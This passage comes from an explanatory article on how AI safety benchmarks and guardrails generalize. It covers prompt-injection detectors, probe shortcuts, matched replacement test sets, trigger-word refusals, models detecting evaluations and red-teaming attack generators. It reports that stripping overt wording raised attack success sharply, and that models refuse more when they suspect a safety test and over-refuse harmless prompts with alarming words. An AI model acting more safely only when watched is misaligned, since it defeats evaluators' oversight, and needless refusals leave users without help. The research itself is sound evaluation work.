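The three strongest guardrails still show large drops after adjusting for the smaller share of harmless prompts in the new set, and Qwen3Guard's drop gets slightly larger. But that smaller share accounts for nearly all of the published gap for Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B, which missed most harmful prompts in both sets.

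The paper's dataset counts are inconsistent. The sources listed in its description of the test data add up to 1,545 prompts instead of 1,445. That description lists 500 and 200 prompts for the two jailbreak collections, while the error analysis lists 401 and 299. The error analysis counts fit the total of 1,445, so the estimates above use them. Both sets of counts include 800 harmful public prompts.

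A bigger problem is that the new prompts were probably harder. Across all the guardrails, the error rate on JailbreakBench's harmful requests ranged from 9% to 28%, depending on the category. It was 55% and 57% on the two public jailbreak collections, and between 77% and 97% on the five main groups of new prompts. Error rates were 27 to 48 points higher on the public jailbreaks than on JailbreakBench's plain requests, although developers had access to both. A difference in how prompts present a request can evidently produce a gap as large as most of those in the table, even when the prompts are equally familiar.

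Young says the new prompts avoid explicitly harmful words, and acknowledges that they may be biased toward styles of attack that seemed likely to succeed. Some of the prompts may not deserve the label "harmful", such as a general question about what protects against social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access), which many people would ask for honest reasons. The annotators agreed closely on the labels, but their agreement doesn't make it a mistake for a guardrail to let such a question through.

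Comparing guardrails gives somewhat better evidence, because they all received the same prompts. By the estimates above, Qwen3Guard's catch rate fell 22 points more than Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B's, though the two had fairly similar scores on the public prompts. The 95% margin of error on that difference is about 12 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Qwen3Guard may have depended more on features of the public prompts. However, it could have learned those features from similar prompts elsewhere, or its developer may have defined harm more narrowly. Young likewise says that the results can't prove contamination.

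The paper recommends treating the ability to generalize as the primary measure of a guardrail, ahead of overall accuracy. The gap is a poor measure of this because a guardrail that flagged prompts at random would have no gap. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B correctly flagged 49.9% of all harmful prompts and let 12.5% through; it apparently gave no readable verdict on the other 38% or so. In 11.1% of its responses, it answered the prompt instead of classifying it. The larger Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B caught nearly as many of the new harmful prompts and correctly allowed 88% of harmless ones, compared with 66% for the 5B model. It looks like the better guardrail despite its 39-point gap. A buyer should look at both the catch rate on unfamiliar attacks and the false-alarm rate.

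### A detector that fell from 1.000 to 0.000

*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) reported an even larger drop. The paper compared a small guardrail its authors were developing with several others, including Protect AI's prompt-injection detector. The Protect AI detector had a perfect F1 score of 1.000 on 50 synthetic prompts that an LLM wrote for the study, but scored 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. Neves and colleagues warned that the synthetic prompts might repeat publicly known attack patterns. They took the drop as evidence that the detector had memorized such patterns and could not generalize to attacks published after its release.

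A difference in task is a more likely explanation. The 200 prompts are JailbreakBench's 100 plainly stated harmful requests and their 100 harmless counterparts. None of them is written to override a system's instructions. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* describes a detector for prompt injections in English that "does not detect jailbreak attacks". A plain harmful request contains even less for an injection detector to find than a jailbreak does.

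An independent test in *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) supports this explanation. The same detector, run on a different collection of prompts, caught none of the plain harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench. AdvBench appeared in 2023, and Protect AI dates the detector to 2024, so the prompts weren't too new for it. The detector did catch every password-extraction attack and 73.6% of jailbreaks, more than its model card suggests.

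In the same test, the detector caught only 8% of indirect injections, which are planted in emails and the outputs of software tools. This task is much closer to the detector's purpose, so the result is better evidence of a failure to generalize than the F1 of zero. The format may have contributed to the low score, because Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, had to flatten conversations into plain text. The sample code on the model card also cuts off input at 512 tokens, and more than half of these injections came at the end of a text. If the test kept that limit, some of the attacks may never have reached the detector.

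The F1 score of zero probably reflects a fixed threshold, although Neves and colleagues present it as the detector's best F1 at any threshold. Flagging all 200 prompts would catch every harmful one and be right half the time, for an F1 of 0.667, so the best score can't be lower than that. Neves and colleagues' own guardrail scored 0.714, not much better than flagging everything, and at that setting it flagged 53% of the harmless prompts.

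The area under the curve (AUC) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The Protect AI detector's AUC on JailbreakBench was 0.600, which means it could barely distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. This is expected, because it was built to detect something other than harmful requests.

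Protect AI measured a much smaller gap on the intended task. Its detector's accuracy was 99.93% on the evaluation dataset used in training and 95.25% on 20,000 prompts from datasets it had not trained on. The detector caught 99.74% of the attacks in those datasets, so most of the extra errors were false alarms. The model card doesn't identify the 20,000 prompts, so it's hard to judge how unfamiliar they were.

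### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin's main experiment measures the gap more systematically. He combined 18 public datasets into a collection of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a secret password. The harmless ones included ordinary questions and emails from the energy company Enron. For testing, he merged two password datasets, which left 17 datasets.

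The classifiers were linear probes. A linear probe produces a score by adding up a language model's activations with learned weights. Activations are the numbers the model computes internally while processing a prompt. Fomin's probes used the activations at the end of the user's message.

The standard way to test such a classifier is cross-validation. The analyst mixes all the prompts, divides them into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, then repeats the process until each part has served as the test. Prompts from every dataset end up in both training and testing. In leave-one-dataset-out testing (LODO), the analyst trains on every dataset except one and tests on the one left out:

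$$\mathrm{LODO}_i=\mathrm{Metric}\big(f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i},\,D_i\big)$$

Here *D*ᵢ is the dataset left out, and *f* is a classifier trained on all the others. The analyst repeats this for each dataset.

With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 under leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing. The chance of ranking a harmless prompt above a malicious one therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. The AUC fell by about 0.08 for a larger model, Gemma-3-27B, and by about 0.15 and 0.17 for two small Qwen models.

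Six of the datasets come with official test prompts, so Fomin could compare accuracy on each dataset when he trained on its other prompts and when he left it out of training entirely.

| Dataset | Accuracy with the dataset in training | Accuracy with the dataset left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks and hijacked instructions) | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
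| Qualifire (jailbreaks and role play) | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron (harmless emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset (injections) | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard (manipulated context) | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples of prompts, so the gaps are approximate, but they vary far too much for one average to predict how a classifier will do on a new dataset. Among datasets left out of training, the detection rate was 90.8% for AdvBench but only 42.8% for HarmBench, which also consists of harmful requests. On InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in the outputs of an agent's tools, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the attacks, while the probe on the smaller Qwen model caught none.

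*False Sense of Security* (2025) found an even wider range for probes that detect malicious input. Their accuracy was above 98% on data like their training data and 15 to 99 points lower on other data, with some scores close to zero. A badly placed threshold is enough to produce such a low score when all the prompts belong to one class, but on a test with equal numbers of malicious and harmless prompts, a probe would have to misclassify nearly every prompt.

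The fixed threshold also explains part of Fomin's accuracy gaps. His probes flagged a prompt when its score exceeded 0.5, but the best threshold for a left-out dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. Someone with labelled examples from the new source could reset the threshold and recover some of the loss. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, but the overall AUC of 0.912 pools scores from separately trained probes, so differences in their score scales could lower it.

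LODO can also understate the gap, because the datasets that remain in training may be closely related to the one left out. This matters for AdvBench and HarmBench, whose detection rate fell from 71.1% to 44.6% when Fomin left out both at once. For Mosscap, LODO instead overstates the gap. Mosscap and the small dataset merged into it supplied all the password-extraction prompts. Leaving it out removes almost a whole type of attack from training, so part of its 20-point gap comes from a change of task.

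### Dataset shortcuts

Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a probe can label these prompts correctly just by recognising which dataset they come from. For example, a probe that has learned what Enron emails look like can label all of them harmless without having learned anything about attacks, and this will raise its cross-validation score.

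The datasets are easy to tell apart. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. It used features from a sparse autoencoder, which converts activations into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. With raw activations, the classifier was right 89.1% of the time.

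This doesn't show that the attack detector uses the same information. To look for features that it relies on only because of particular datasets, Fomin defined the coefficient retention of feature *j* as

$$r_j=\min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

where *w*ⱼ is the feature's weight in a classifier trained on everything, and *w*ⱼ^(−*i*) is its weight when dataset *i* is left out. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full classifier and weights of 1.9, 2.1 and 0.06 when the analyst leaves out each of three datasets in turn. The ratios are 0.95, 1.05 and 0.03, so its retention is 0.03. Nearly all of its apparent value came from the third dataset. A negative retention means that the feature's weight changed sign, so it went from counting as evidence of an attack to counting as evidence against one, or the reverse.

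Fomin classed a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this rule, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B, and 22 of 50 for Gemma-3-27B. Eight of Llama's 14 were active about as often on harmless prompts as on malicious ones, so a simple check could have caught them. The other six were clearly more common in malicious prompts and looked like real signs of an attack until he left out the relevant dataset. The count depends heavily on the cutoff: for Llama, the share of shortcuts is 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with a cutoff of 0.7.

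A feature can also have low retention because it detects a real attack pattern that is rare outside one dataset. For example, a feature that correctly detects attempts to extract a password would lose much of its weight without Mosscap, because the classifier would have few examples to learn it from. Mosscap accounted for six of the shortcuts, and some of these may be such patterns.

When Fomin deleted all 14 shortcuts, the AUC moved by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. He doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. In another experiment, he removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. Accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points on average, whereas removing random directions made almost no difference. On individual datasets, accuracy rose by 21 points on LLMail, a set of injections in emails, and fell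 by 34 on InjecAgent. The information that identifies a dataset seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack, so deleting one damages the other. None of the seven remedies he tried improved average accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

Leakage between datasets doesn't explain the results either. About 10.5% of the prompts had an exact duplicate in another dataset, but all of these were harmless, and Fomin concludes that deleting them would, if anything, widen the gap. Accuracy also dropped by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that mix malicious and harmless prompts, so the gap isn't confined to datasets with a single label. His experiments are strong evidence that cross-validation overstates how well these classifiers handle a new dataset, but they don't show how much of the gap comes from shortcuts and how much from differences in difficulty and task.

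### Matched replacement prompts

A tester who wants to measure the effect of familiarity alone needs new prompts that are as hard as the old ones and test the same thing. Even the carefully made replacement ImageNet photographs were probably a little harder than the originals. The best example to follow for attack data is GSM1k, a set of 1,205 math problems that mirrors the widely used GSM8K. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*.

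Human annotators wrote all the problems, without help from language models. Each annotator saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve and wrote a new one that took that many steps. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded the problem if their answers didn't match it. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed this and a later quality check. The team then dropped 170 so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K, because models tend to do worse with bigger numbers.

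The team then tested the match in several ways. Nineteen annotators who had not written any of the problems tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem from a set of five. They succeeded 21.83% of the time, against 20% for guessing. People also solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, so the new set was probably no harder. Finally, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which were trained only on data from before GSM8K appeared in 2021, did about equally well on both sets. Neither could have trained on GSM8K, so a clear difference in their scores would have meant that the sets were not equally hard.

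Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems in GSM1k. The Phi and Mistral model families did worse on them at almost every size, while the leading models showed little or no drop. Even the affected models could often solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, lost 6% but still solved more than half. These drops are far smaller than the gaps for the strongest guardrails in Young's study, where the prompts were not matched for difficulty. The comparison is only suggestive, because a model has to reason to solve a new math problem but may learn to refuse attacks by recognizing surface patterns.

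A drop on matched problems doesn't prove that a model memorized the originals. Zhang and colleagues checked whether models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K also had larger drops. They found a moderate rank correlation of 0.36, with some exceptions. Two versions of the same Mixtral model had similar drops, although one assigned the text the highest probability of any model and the other the lowest. The Llemma models had trained on a few GSM8K problems and showed almost no drop. Developers can also fit a model to a benchmark by gathering similar training data or by choosing the version that scores best on it. A matched set measures the combined effect of memorization and these practices, which is arguably more useful to a buyer than a measure of memorization alone.

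Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, used stricter tests of similarity on a benchmark closer to safety. They wrote new questions to match one category of TruthfulQA, the test of common falsehoods. They accepted the replacement set only if it passed four tests:

- Models trained only on data from before TruthfulQA's release had to do about equally well on both sets.
- The similarities between question embeddings had to look alike in the two sets.
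- A classifier trained to tell the sets apart had to do no better than chance.
- People had to be unable to pick out the new questions.

Twenty models then answered both versions, and some scored up to 16 points higher on the public questions. The difference was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5 and 11.1 for GPT-4.

Passing such tests shows only that nobody detected a difference. For Davinci-002, one of the older models, the difference between the sets was −3.3 points with an uncertainty of 8.0, so the test could have missed a sizeable difference in difficulty. Older models are also generally weaker, and if a model gets nearly every question wrong, its scores can't show which set is harder. To get more information from the older models, Haimes and colleagues let them choose several answers and showed them worked examples.

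They also had to leave out about half of TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA built that half by discarding questions that an early version of GPT-3 answered correctly, and that model is no longer available to repeat the filtering. Attack sets are often filtered in a similar way. StrongREJECT kept only requests that leading models refused at the time, so building a faithful replacement would require the same models or a good substitute. The replacement would also have to match the original in the severity, disguise tactics, language and length of its requests, and the same judge would have to score both sets.

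### Adding a control system

Even a careful match will be imperfect, so a tester can also run both sets on a control system trained before the public set appeared. The control can't have trained on either set, so any difference between its scores on the two must come from the prompts. Subtracting that difference from the gap between the tested system's scores estimates the effect of familiarity. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

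As a hypothetical example, suppose a tester has 400 public attack prompts and 400 matched replacements, and measures these attack success rates:

| System | Public prompts | Replacement prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested system | 4% | 18% | 14 points |
| Control system | 20% | 26% | 6 points |

The estimate is

$$(18-4)-(26-20)=8\ \text{points}$$

The raw gap of 14 points overstates the effect of familiarity, because the replacements were also somewhat harder for the control system. If the four results are independent, the 95% margin of error is about 7 points, so the true effect could be from about 1 to 15 points. With only 100 prompts in each set, the size of JailbreakBench's harmful half, the margin would be about 14 points, and the tester couldn't rule out an effect of zero.

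The subtraction assumes that harder prompts raise both systems' success rates by the same number of points. This is doubtful when one system starts at 4% and the other at 20%. The tester could instead assume that harder prompts multiply both systems' odds of success by the same factor. The control's odds rise from 0.25 to 0.35, a factor of about 1.4, which would raise the tested system's success rate from 4% to only about 5.5%. Familiarity would then account for about 12.5 of the 14 points. A tester should report the estimates from both assumptions, or look for a control that scores close to the tested system on the public prompts.

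Such controls are hard to find for attack data. A control for AdvBench would have to date from before mid-2023, when many open models had little safety training. If a model complies with nearly every request, the attack success rate is near 100% on both sets, so the model can't show which set is harder. The control must also have had no exposure to the older collections that the public set borrowed from.

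A developer can do better by training two copies of the same system, one on data that includes the public set and closely related prompts, and one on data that excludes them. The copies would start with the same abilities, so the assumption of equal effects would be much more plausible. This is also the only design discussed here that could show which training data caused the gap. It would take fairly little compute for a small guardrail. For a large model, the developer would probably have to limit the comparison to the final stage of safety training, so both copies would still have been trained on any public prompts used in earlier stages.

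## Trigger words and recognition of test prompts

A model could get a low ASR by refusing whenever certain alarming words appear, or by being more cautious when a prompt looks like a test. The score would then overstate how well the model recognises and declines harmful requests that lack those features, much as dataset shortcuts inflate the scores of guardrail classifiers.

### How openly the public prompts state their intent

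Golchin and Wetter counted the most frequent words and phrases in AdvBench and the 200 standard goals of HarmBench combined. They left out words such as "write" and "develop", which only tell the model to produce something, and looked at the 40 most common single words, word pairs and three-word phrases. Many, such as "commit identity theft", named a crime outright. Others, such as "without getting caught", contained only neutral words but revealed the intent behind a request. Golchin and Wetter call such expressions triggering cues and argue that even attackers with little skill rarely write so openly.

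The word counts describe AdvBench better than HarmBench, because AdvBench supplies 520 of the 720 prompts and its near-duplicates repeat the same phrases. Golchin and Wetter base their claim about real attackers on earlier security research and general plausibility, not on word counts from real attacks. The claim is convincing about people who expect a filter and want to get past it, but less convincing about people who ask a chatbot about a crime without thinking about safeguards. AdvBench's prompts are also only seed goals, so Zou and colleagues had no reason to disguise them.

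When Golchin and Wetter removed the overt wording, the mean ASR over ten models rose from 3.86% to 87.54% on AdvBench. The increases were similar on HarmBench (10.55% to 79.10%) and StrongREJECT (3.54% to 88.06%). They conclude that models refuse these prompts largely because of the triggering cues, not the malicious intent.

An increase this large is strong evidence that the original scores overstate safety, but weaker evidence about why the models had refused. A phrase like "without getting caught" is evidence of bad intent, and a careful person might also be less suspicious of a request without it. A model that fully understood the harm could answer the rewritten prompt for the same reason.

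### Changing a single word

In *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita replaced only one alarming word in a harmful prompt with a milder synonym. They tested eight open-weight models, five of them from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, on prompts from the toxic part of OR-Bench, a benchmark of unnecessary refusals. For each model, they used only prompts that it normally refused, and drew ten responses to each version. One judge checked whether each response was a refusal, and another checked whether it was harmful.

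| Model | Fall in refusals (points) | Change in harmful responses (points) | 95% interval for that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 15.7 | −1.4 | −4.3 to 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 19.5 | +2.6 | 0.9 to 4.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 11.4 | +1.0 | 0.4 to 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.1 | +0.2 | 0.0 to 0.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 7.6 | +0.4 | 0.0 to 1.0 |

Refusals clearly fell in all five Qwen models, but harmful responses clearly rose only in the 2B and 4B models, and not by much. The 27B model gave about one more harmful response for every 19 refusals lost. The other three models, from Meta, Google and Microsoft, had small but clear increases in harmful responses of 1.2 to 4.1 points.

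Refusals can fall without a matching rise in harm partly because the first judge counted only explicit refusals, in which the model said that it could not, would not or was not allowed to do what the user asked. A response that steered the user towards something harmless without explicitly refusing therefore counted as a non-refusal.

The edits also changed the meaning of some requests. Zhang and colleagues had two models that had not drafted the synonyms judge whether each edited prompt still made the same request. GPT-6 Luna judged that 58% of the edited harmful prompts did, and Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that 71% did. On the prompts that GPT-6 Luna judged unchanged in meaning, refusals fell by 1 to 11 points across the eight models, compared with 8 to 23 points on all the edited prompts. Some of the larger drop was therefore probably a sensible response to milder requests.

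Adding a word gives cleaner evidence that vocabulary matters, because the original request stays in place. Zhang and colleagues added an unrelated word associated with harm to the end of 130 harmful prompts that all eight models answered at least some of the time. Refusals rose by 10 to 49 points, depending on the model. In a related test of Qwen3.5-4B, they counted only cases where the model could reliably identify the stray word in a separate chat. Refusals still rose by 19 to 33 points, depending on the word's position in the prompt.

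When the team added highly alarming words to harmless prompts, Qwen3.5-4B's refusals rose by 37 points. Nearly all of these refusals treated the added word as part of the request, so the model may have misinterpreted the prompt as asking for something offensive, rather than reacting to the word without considering its meaning.

The same sensitivity causes unnecessary refusals. On harmless OR-Bench prompts that most of the models refused, replacing the most alarming word cut refusals by 5 to 29 points. Training a model to refuse prompts with alarming words could therefore improve its AdvBench score while making it less useful to people with innocent questions about poisons or weapons. Zhang and colleagues recommend that safety tests control for vocabulary, because a benchmark's refusal rate depends on the words in its prompts.

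### Why the two results differ

Golchin and Wetter's ASR measures harmful responses, so it should be compared with the change in harmful responses in the table above. The results are then even further apart, with a rise of about 84 points on AdvBench and changes of −1.4 to +2.6 points in the Qwen3.5 models.

Differences between the models probably explain little of this. Golchin and Wetter mostly tested larger commercial models but also included Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model from an earlier Qwen generation. Its ASR on AdvBench rose from 4.35% to 92.27%.

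The extent of the editing is a better explanation. Golchin and Wetter removed all the overt wording, whereas Zhang and colleagues left most of the evidence of harmful intent in place. Zhang and colleagues' method also edited only 64% of the harmful prompts. For about a quarter, they found no synonym that kept the meaning but wasn't associated with harm, as with "bomb". The prompts they could edit may therefore not represent those where a single word matters most.

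Golchin and Wetter also scored responses to the original and rewritten prompts under different instructions. A response to a rewritten prompt had to be unsafe by a standard based on the original request, and practical enough to use. The second condition made little difference, as 88.16% of responses on AdvBench were unsafe and 87.54% were both unsafe and practical. The judge agreed with the majority of three human experts on the safety of 90 out of 100 responses. But most of the 100 fell into one category, so a judge that always gave the more common answer would also have agreed fairly often. The same model rewrote the prompts and judged the responses.

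A judge can be particularly unreliable when a request looks harmless. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of prompts written in code, tested its yes-or-no jailbreak judge on four models' responses to ordinary harmless requests. The judge labeled 61% to 70% of the responses as successful jailbreaks, so it was mostly detecting that the model hadn't refused. Golchin and Wetter use five-point scales and specific criteria, which should reduce this error, but they don't report how often their judge finds harm in answers to harmless requests. Judge error could explain some of the 84-point rise, though probably not most of it.

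The teams also disagree about which words are part of a request. Golchin and Wetter list "without getting caught" as a triggering cue, while Zhang and colleagues use the same phrase as an example of wording whose removal changes the request. Zhang and colleagues' two outside judges accepted only 7% to 13% of the prompts with such phrases removed as asking for the same thing. If removing one phrase often changes the request, removing all the overt wording could change it more. Golchin and Wetter told their judge to rate a response as safer if it no longer served the original intent, which should catch many of these changes, but nobody independent compared the rewritten prompts with the originals.

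The two results are compatible if refusal depends on how much evidence of bad intent a prompt contains and a single word is rarely enough to change the outcome. Testing this would require making both kinds of edit to the same prompts, with the same models and judge.

Such a test should also include harmless requests in both overt and neutral wording. A model that refuses because of trigger words will refuse overtly worded requests whether or not they are harmful, while one that recognises harm will refuse harmful requests in either wording. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* reports that Llama-3.1-8B refused about 99% of harmful coded prompts. That figure alone doesn't show whether the model understood the prompts or refused anything in code.

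*Compositional Unalignment* (2026), an audit of models that process both images and text, instead examines the content of refusals. It judges separately whether a response shows awareness of the specific hazard and whether it withholds help. It calls a refusal "genuine" if it shows that awareness and "blind" if it doesn't, whereas an ASR treats both as the same. However, a model that recognises a hazard and declines in one short sentence is also labelled "blind", so the method can underestimate the model's understanding of hazards.

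### Detecting a test and acting on it

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It could inflate safety scores if the model then behaves more cautiously than it would with real users. In June 2026, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues separately measured whether models detect a test and whether they change their behaviour because of it. Their paper, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, reports eight experiments on 37 open-weight models from seven families.

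In the main detection experiment, the models classified each of 500 chat transcripts as coming from an evaluation or from real use. Twenty-four models did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, had an AUC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Instruction tuning, which trains a raw language model to follow requests, raised the AUC by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family. A tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07.

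The transcripts didn't separate the purpose of a prompt from its format. Nayan and colleagues therefore used a second dataset of 5,733 prompts, in which some real-use prompts look like benchmark questions and some test prompts look casual. The best AUC fell to 0.622. Two of the stronger detectors, Gemma2-9B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, fell to 0.508 and 0.491, no better than guessing. Both labelled nearly all benchmark-style prompts as tests, including those from real use. Format clearly misled these two models, but it may not account for the whole drop, because the datasets differ in other ways too.

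The models' internal activations may contain more information than their answers. When Nayan and colleagues reworded questions about whether a model was under developer oversight, Gemma2-9B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%. A classifier trained on its activations still separated test from deployment questions with an AUC of at least 0.98. But on the dataset that separates format from purpose, classifiers for ten Gemma models reached AUCs of only 0.63 to 0.75, even at each model's best layer. This suggests that the internal signal also depends partly on format.

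To measure behaviour, the team gave 35 models 200 HarmBench prompts, with and without added statements about the situation. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original prompts. Compliance fell to 13.2% when they were told that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when they were told that the situation was real. The drop looks more like a general response to being told that the answer matters than like caution specific to tests. If models were cautious only during tests, the two statements should have had opposite effects.

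The measured effects depended heavily on the scoring method. Scoring with an LLM judge gave 21 statistically significant changes among 140 combinations of model and framing, while keyword matching gave one. Results for 120 harmless control prompts showed almost no change when identical text was run again, so testing added very little random variation. The control doesn't show how the added statements would affect harmless prompts, because the text was the same each time.

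Refusals could also change with almost no change in compliance. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B answered 2,587 pairs of tasks that differed only in whether the task was described as real or hypothetical. It refused 16.5% of the real versions and 10.7% of the hypothetical ones, but complied with 11.2% and 11.4% respectively. Nearly all of the drop in refusals was matched by a rise in ambiguous answers, so a test that counted only refusals would have made the loss of safety look much bigger.

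Models that were better at identifying evaluation transcripts were less affected by the statements added to HarmBench prompts. The rank correlation was −0.79 and barely changed after adjusting for model size. Only one of the 15 correlations between the study's six measures was significant, so a model's score on one form of evaluation awareness is a poor predictor of its scores on the others.

### What remarks about testing reveal

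Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, sometimes remark that a prompt may be a test. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, drew 500 responses from Qwen3-32B to each of 55 harmful prompts, chosen because they produced the most such remarks. The model refused 34.7% of the time when it made no such remark, 42.6% when it wrote that the user might be testing its abilities, and 79.8% when it wrote that the user might be testing its safety.

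These are correlations, and the most obviously dangerous prompts may cause both more remarks and more refusals. The pattern was weaker but still clear when every prompt had equal weight, with refusal rates of 38.8% without a remark and 73.6% with a remark about safety testing. Zhuang and Aranguri also inserted such remarks into the model's reasoning and found that compliance changed, but their paper contradicts itself on whether remarks about safety testing raised or lowered it. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether these remarks cause refusals.

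A more direct experiment suggests that the remarks themselves have little effect. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), Feng, Minegishi and colleagues found that 12.6% to 51.8% of responses to AgentHarm, SORRY-Bench and StrongREJECT mentioned a test, depending on the model and benchmark. They identified the 5,000 neurons whose activity differed most between these remarks and the rest of the reasoning, and fixed their activity at its usual level in text without such remarks. This cut the share of responses with a remark to at most 1.4%.

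Refusals also fell in QwQ-32B, but the loss of the remarks explained only 4% to 10% of that fall. About half came from parts of the same neurons' output that directly promote refusal. Feng and colleagues therefore show that an intervention meant to suppress evaluation awareness can reduce refusals in another way. This may also help explain a puzzling result from Nayan and colleagues, who pushed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations towards "evaluation" and found that HarmBench attacks succeeded more often.

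None of these studies shows that a model recognises AdvBench, HarmBench or any other public attack set. Feng and colleagues counted general remarks about testing on public benchmarks, and Nayan and colleagues tested general cues. A model could make such a remark about a prompt it had never seen, because a bare request for a crime tutorial looks like something a tester would write. A model would give evidence of specific recognition if it named the right dataset, or if it mentioned testing more often on public prompts than on new ones matched for content and format.

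### Why new wording is not enough

A newly worded attack prompt can keep every feature that makes the old one look like a test. It may still be a single message with no earlier conversation, describe a complete crime in one sentence, and give no reason for wanting the answer. Gemma2-9B-Instruct relied on format to recognize tests, so it would probably also classify a benchmark-style prompt written today as a test.

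Rewording can also unpredictably change how well models detect tests. When Nayan and colleagues replaced the oversight questions with neutral paraphrases, 13 of 36 models became significantly worse at telling test questions from deployment questions, while others improved. A tester who only paraphrases a benchmark therefore can't assume the new version looks more like real use.

The matched replacement sets described earlier don't solve this problem, because they deliberately keep the original format. Suppose a model has an ASR of 3% on public prompts, 5% on matched new ones and 15% when the same new requests appear in ordinary conversations. Comparing only the first two would show a 2-point gap and miss the further 10-point rise. That rise might occur because the model recognizes the test less often, but a longer conversation could also make the attack harder to resist.

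Nayan and colleagues recommend pairing test-like and realistic versions of each prompt and checking that both ask for the same thing. They also advise varying the templates and reporting the direction and size of any change in behaviour. For attack data, the pairs should include harmless requests too, since a realistic conversation may make a model more willing to answer everything.

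## Automated generation of new and varied attacks

Writing new attack prompts by hand is slow, so researchers have built generators, usually language models, to write them. The generator sends prompts to a target, a judge scores the responses, and the scores guide what the generator writes next. The main difficulty is that a generator rewarded only for success tends to find one attack that works and then produce small variations on it.

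### Why generators repeat themselves

Many generators learn by reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely. Suppose one attack succeeds 90% of the time and another 80%. A generator rewarded only for success does best by always producing the first attack, because any mixture of the two has a lower average success rate.

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) measured the success rate and diversity of automated attacks on GPT-4 Turbo. Attackers trained only for success succeeded 96% of the time, but their attacks were nearly identical, with a mean embedding distance of 0.02. An untrained attacker given one example for each goal had a mean distance of 0.24 and succeeded 1% of the time.

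In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) made the attack generator's output more random by raising its temperature from 0.7 to 2.0. This increased diversity, but much less than directly rewarding novelty did. A stronger penalty for departing from an ordinary language model made the attacks more varied but less successful.

The usual remedy is to add a term for diversity or novelty to the objective:

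$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\big[S(x)+\lambda N(x)\big]$$

Here π is the generator, *S*(*x*) is the judge's score for the target's response to prompt *x*, and *N*(*x*) measures how much *x* differs from other prompts, often the generator's own earlier ones. The weight λ sets how much success the generator should give up for novelty. The table shows the total reward for three invented prompts.

| Prompt | Success | Novelty | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
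|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar attack | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Unfamiliar attack | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Harmless nonsense | 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The familiar attack gets the highest reward at a weight of 0.5, so the generator keeps repeating it, while nonsense gets the highest reward at a weight of 2. The unfamiliar attack comes out ahead only at weights between 0.8 and 1.25, and a designer can't know that range in advance. Hong and colleagues used the same weights in all their experiments but acknowledge that the right ones may depend on the model and the task.

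Multiplying success by novelty avoids part of the problem. The three products are 0.09, 0.30 and 0, so the unfamiliar attack scores highest and nonsense scores zero. Beutel and colleagues multiply their rewards so that the attacker can't neglect any of them.

### Quality-diversity search

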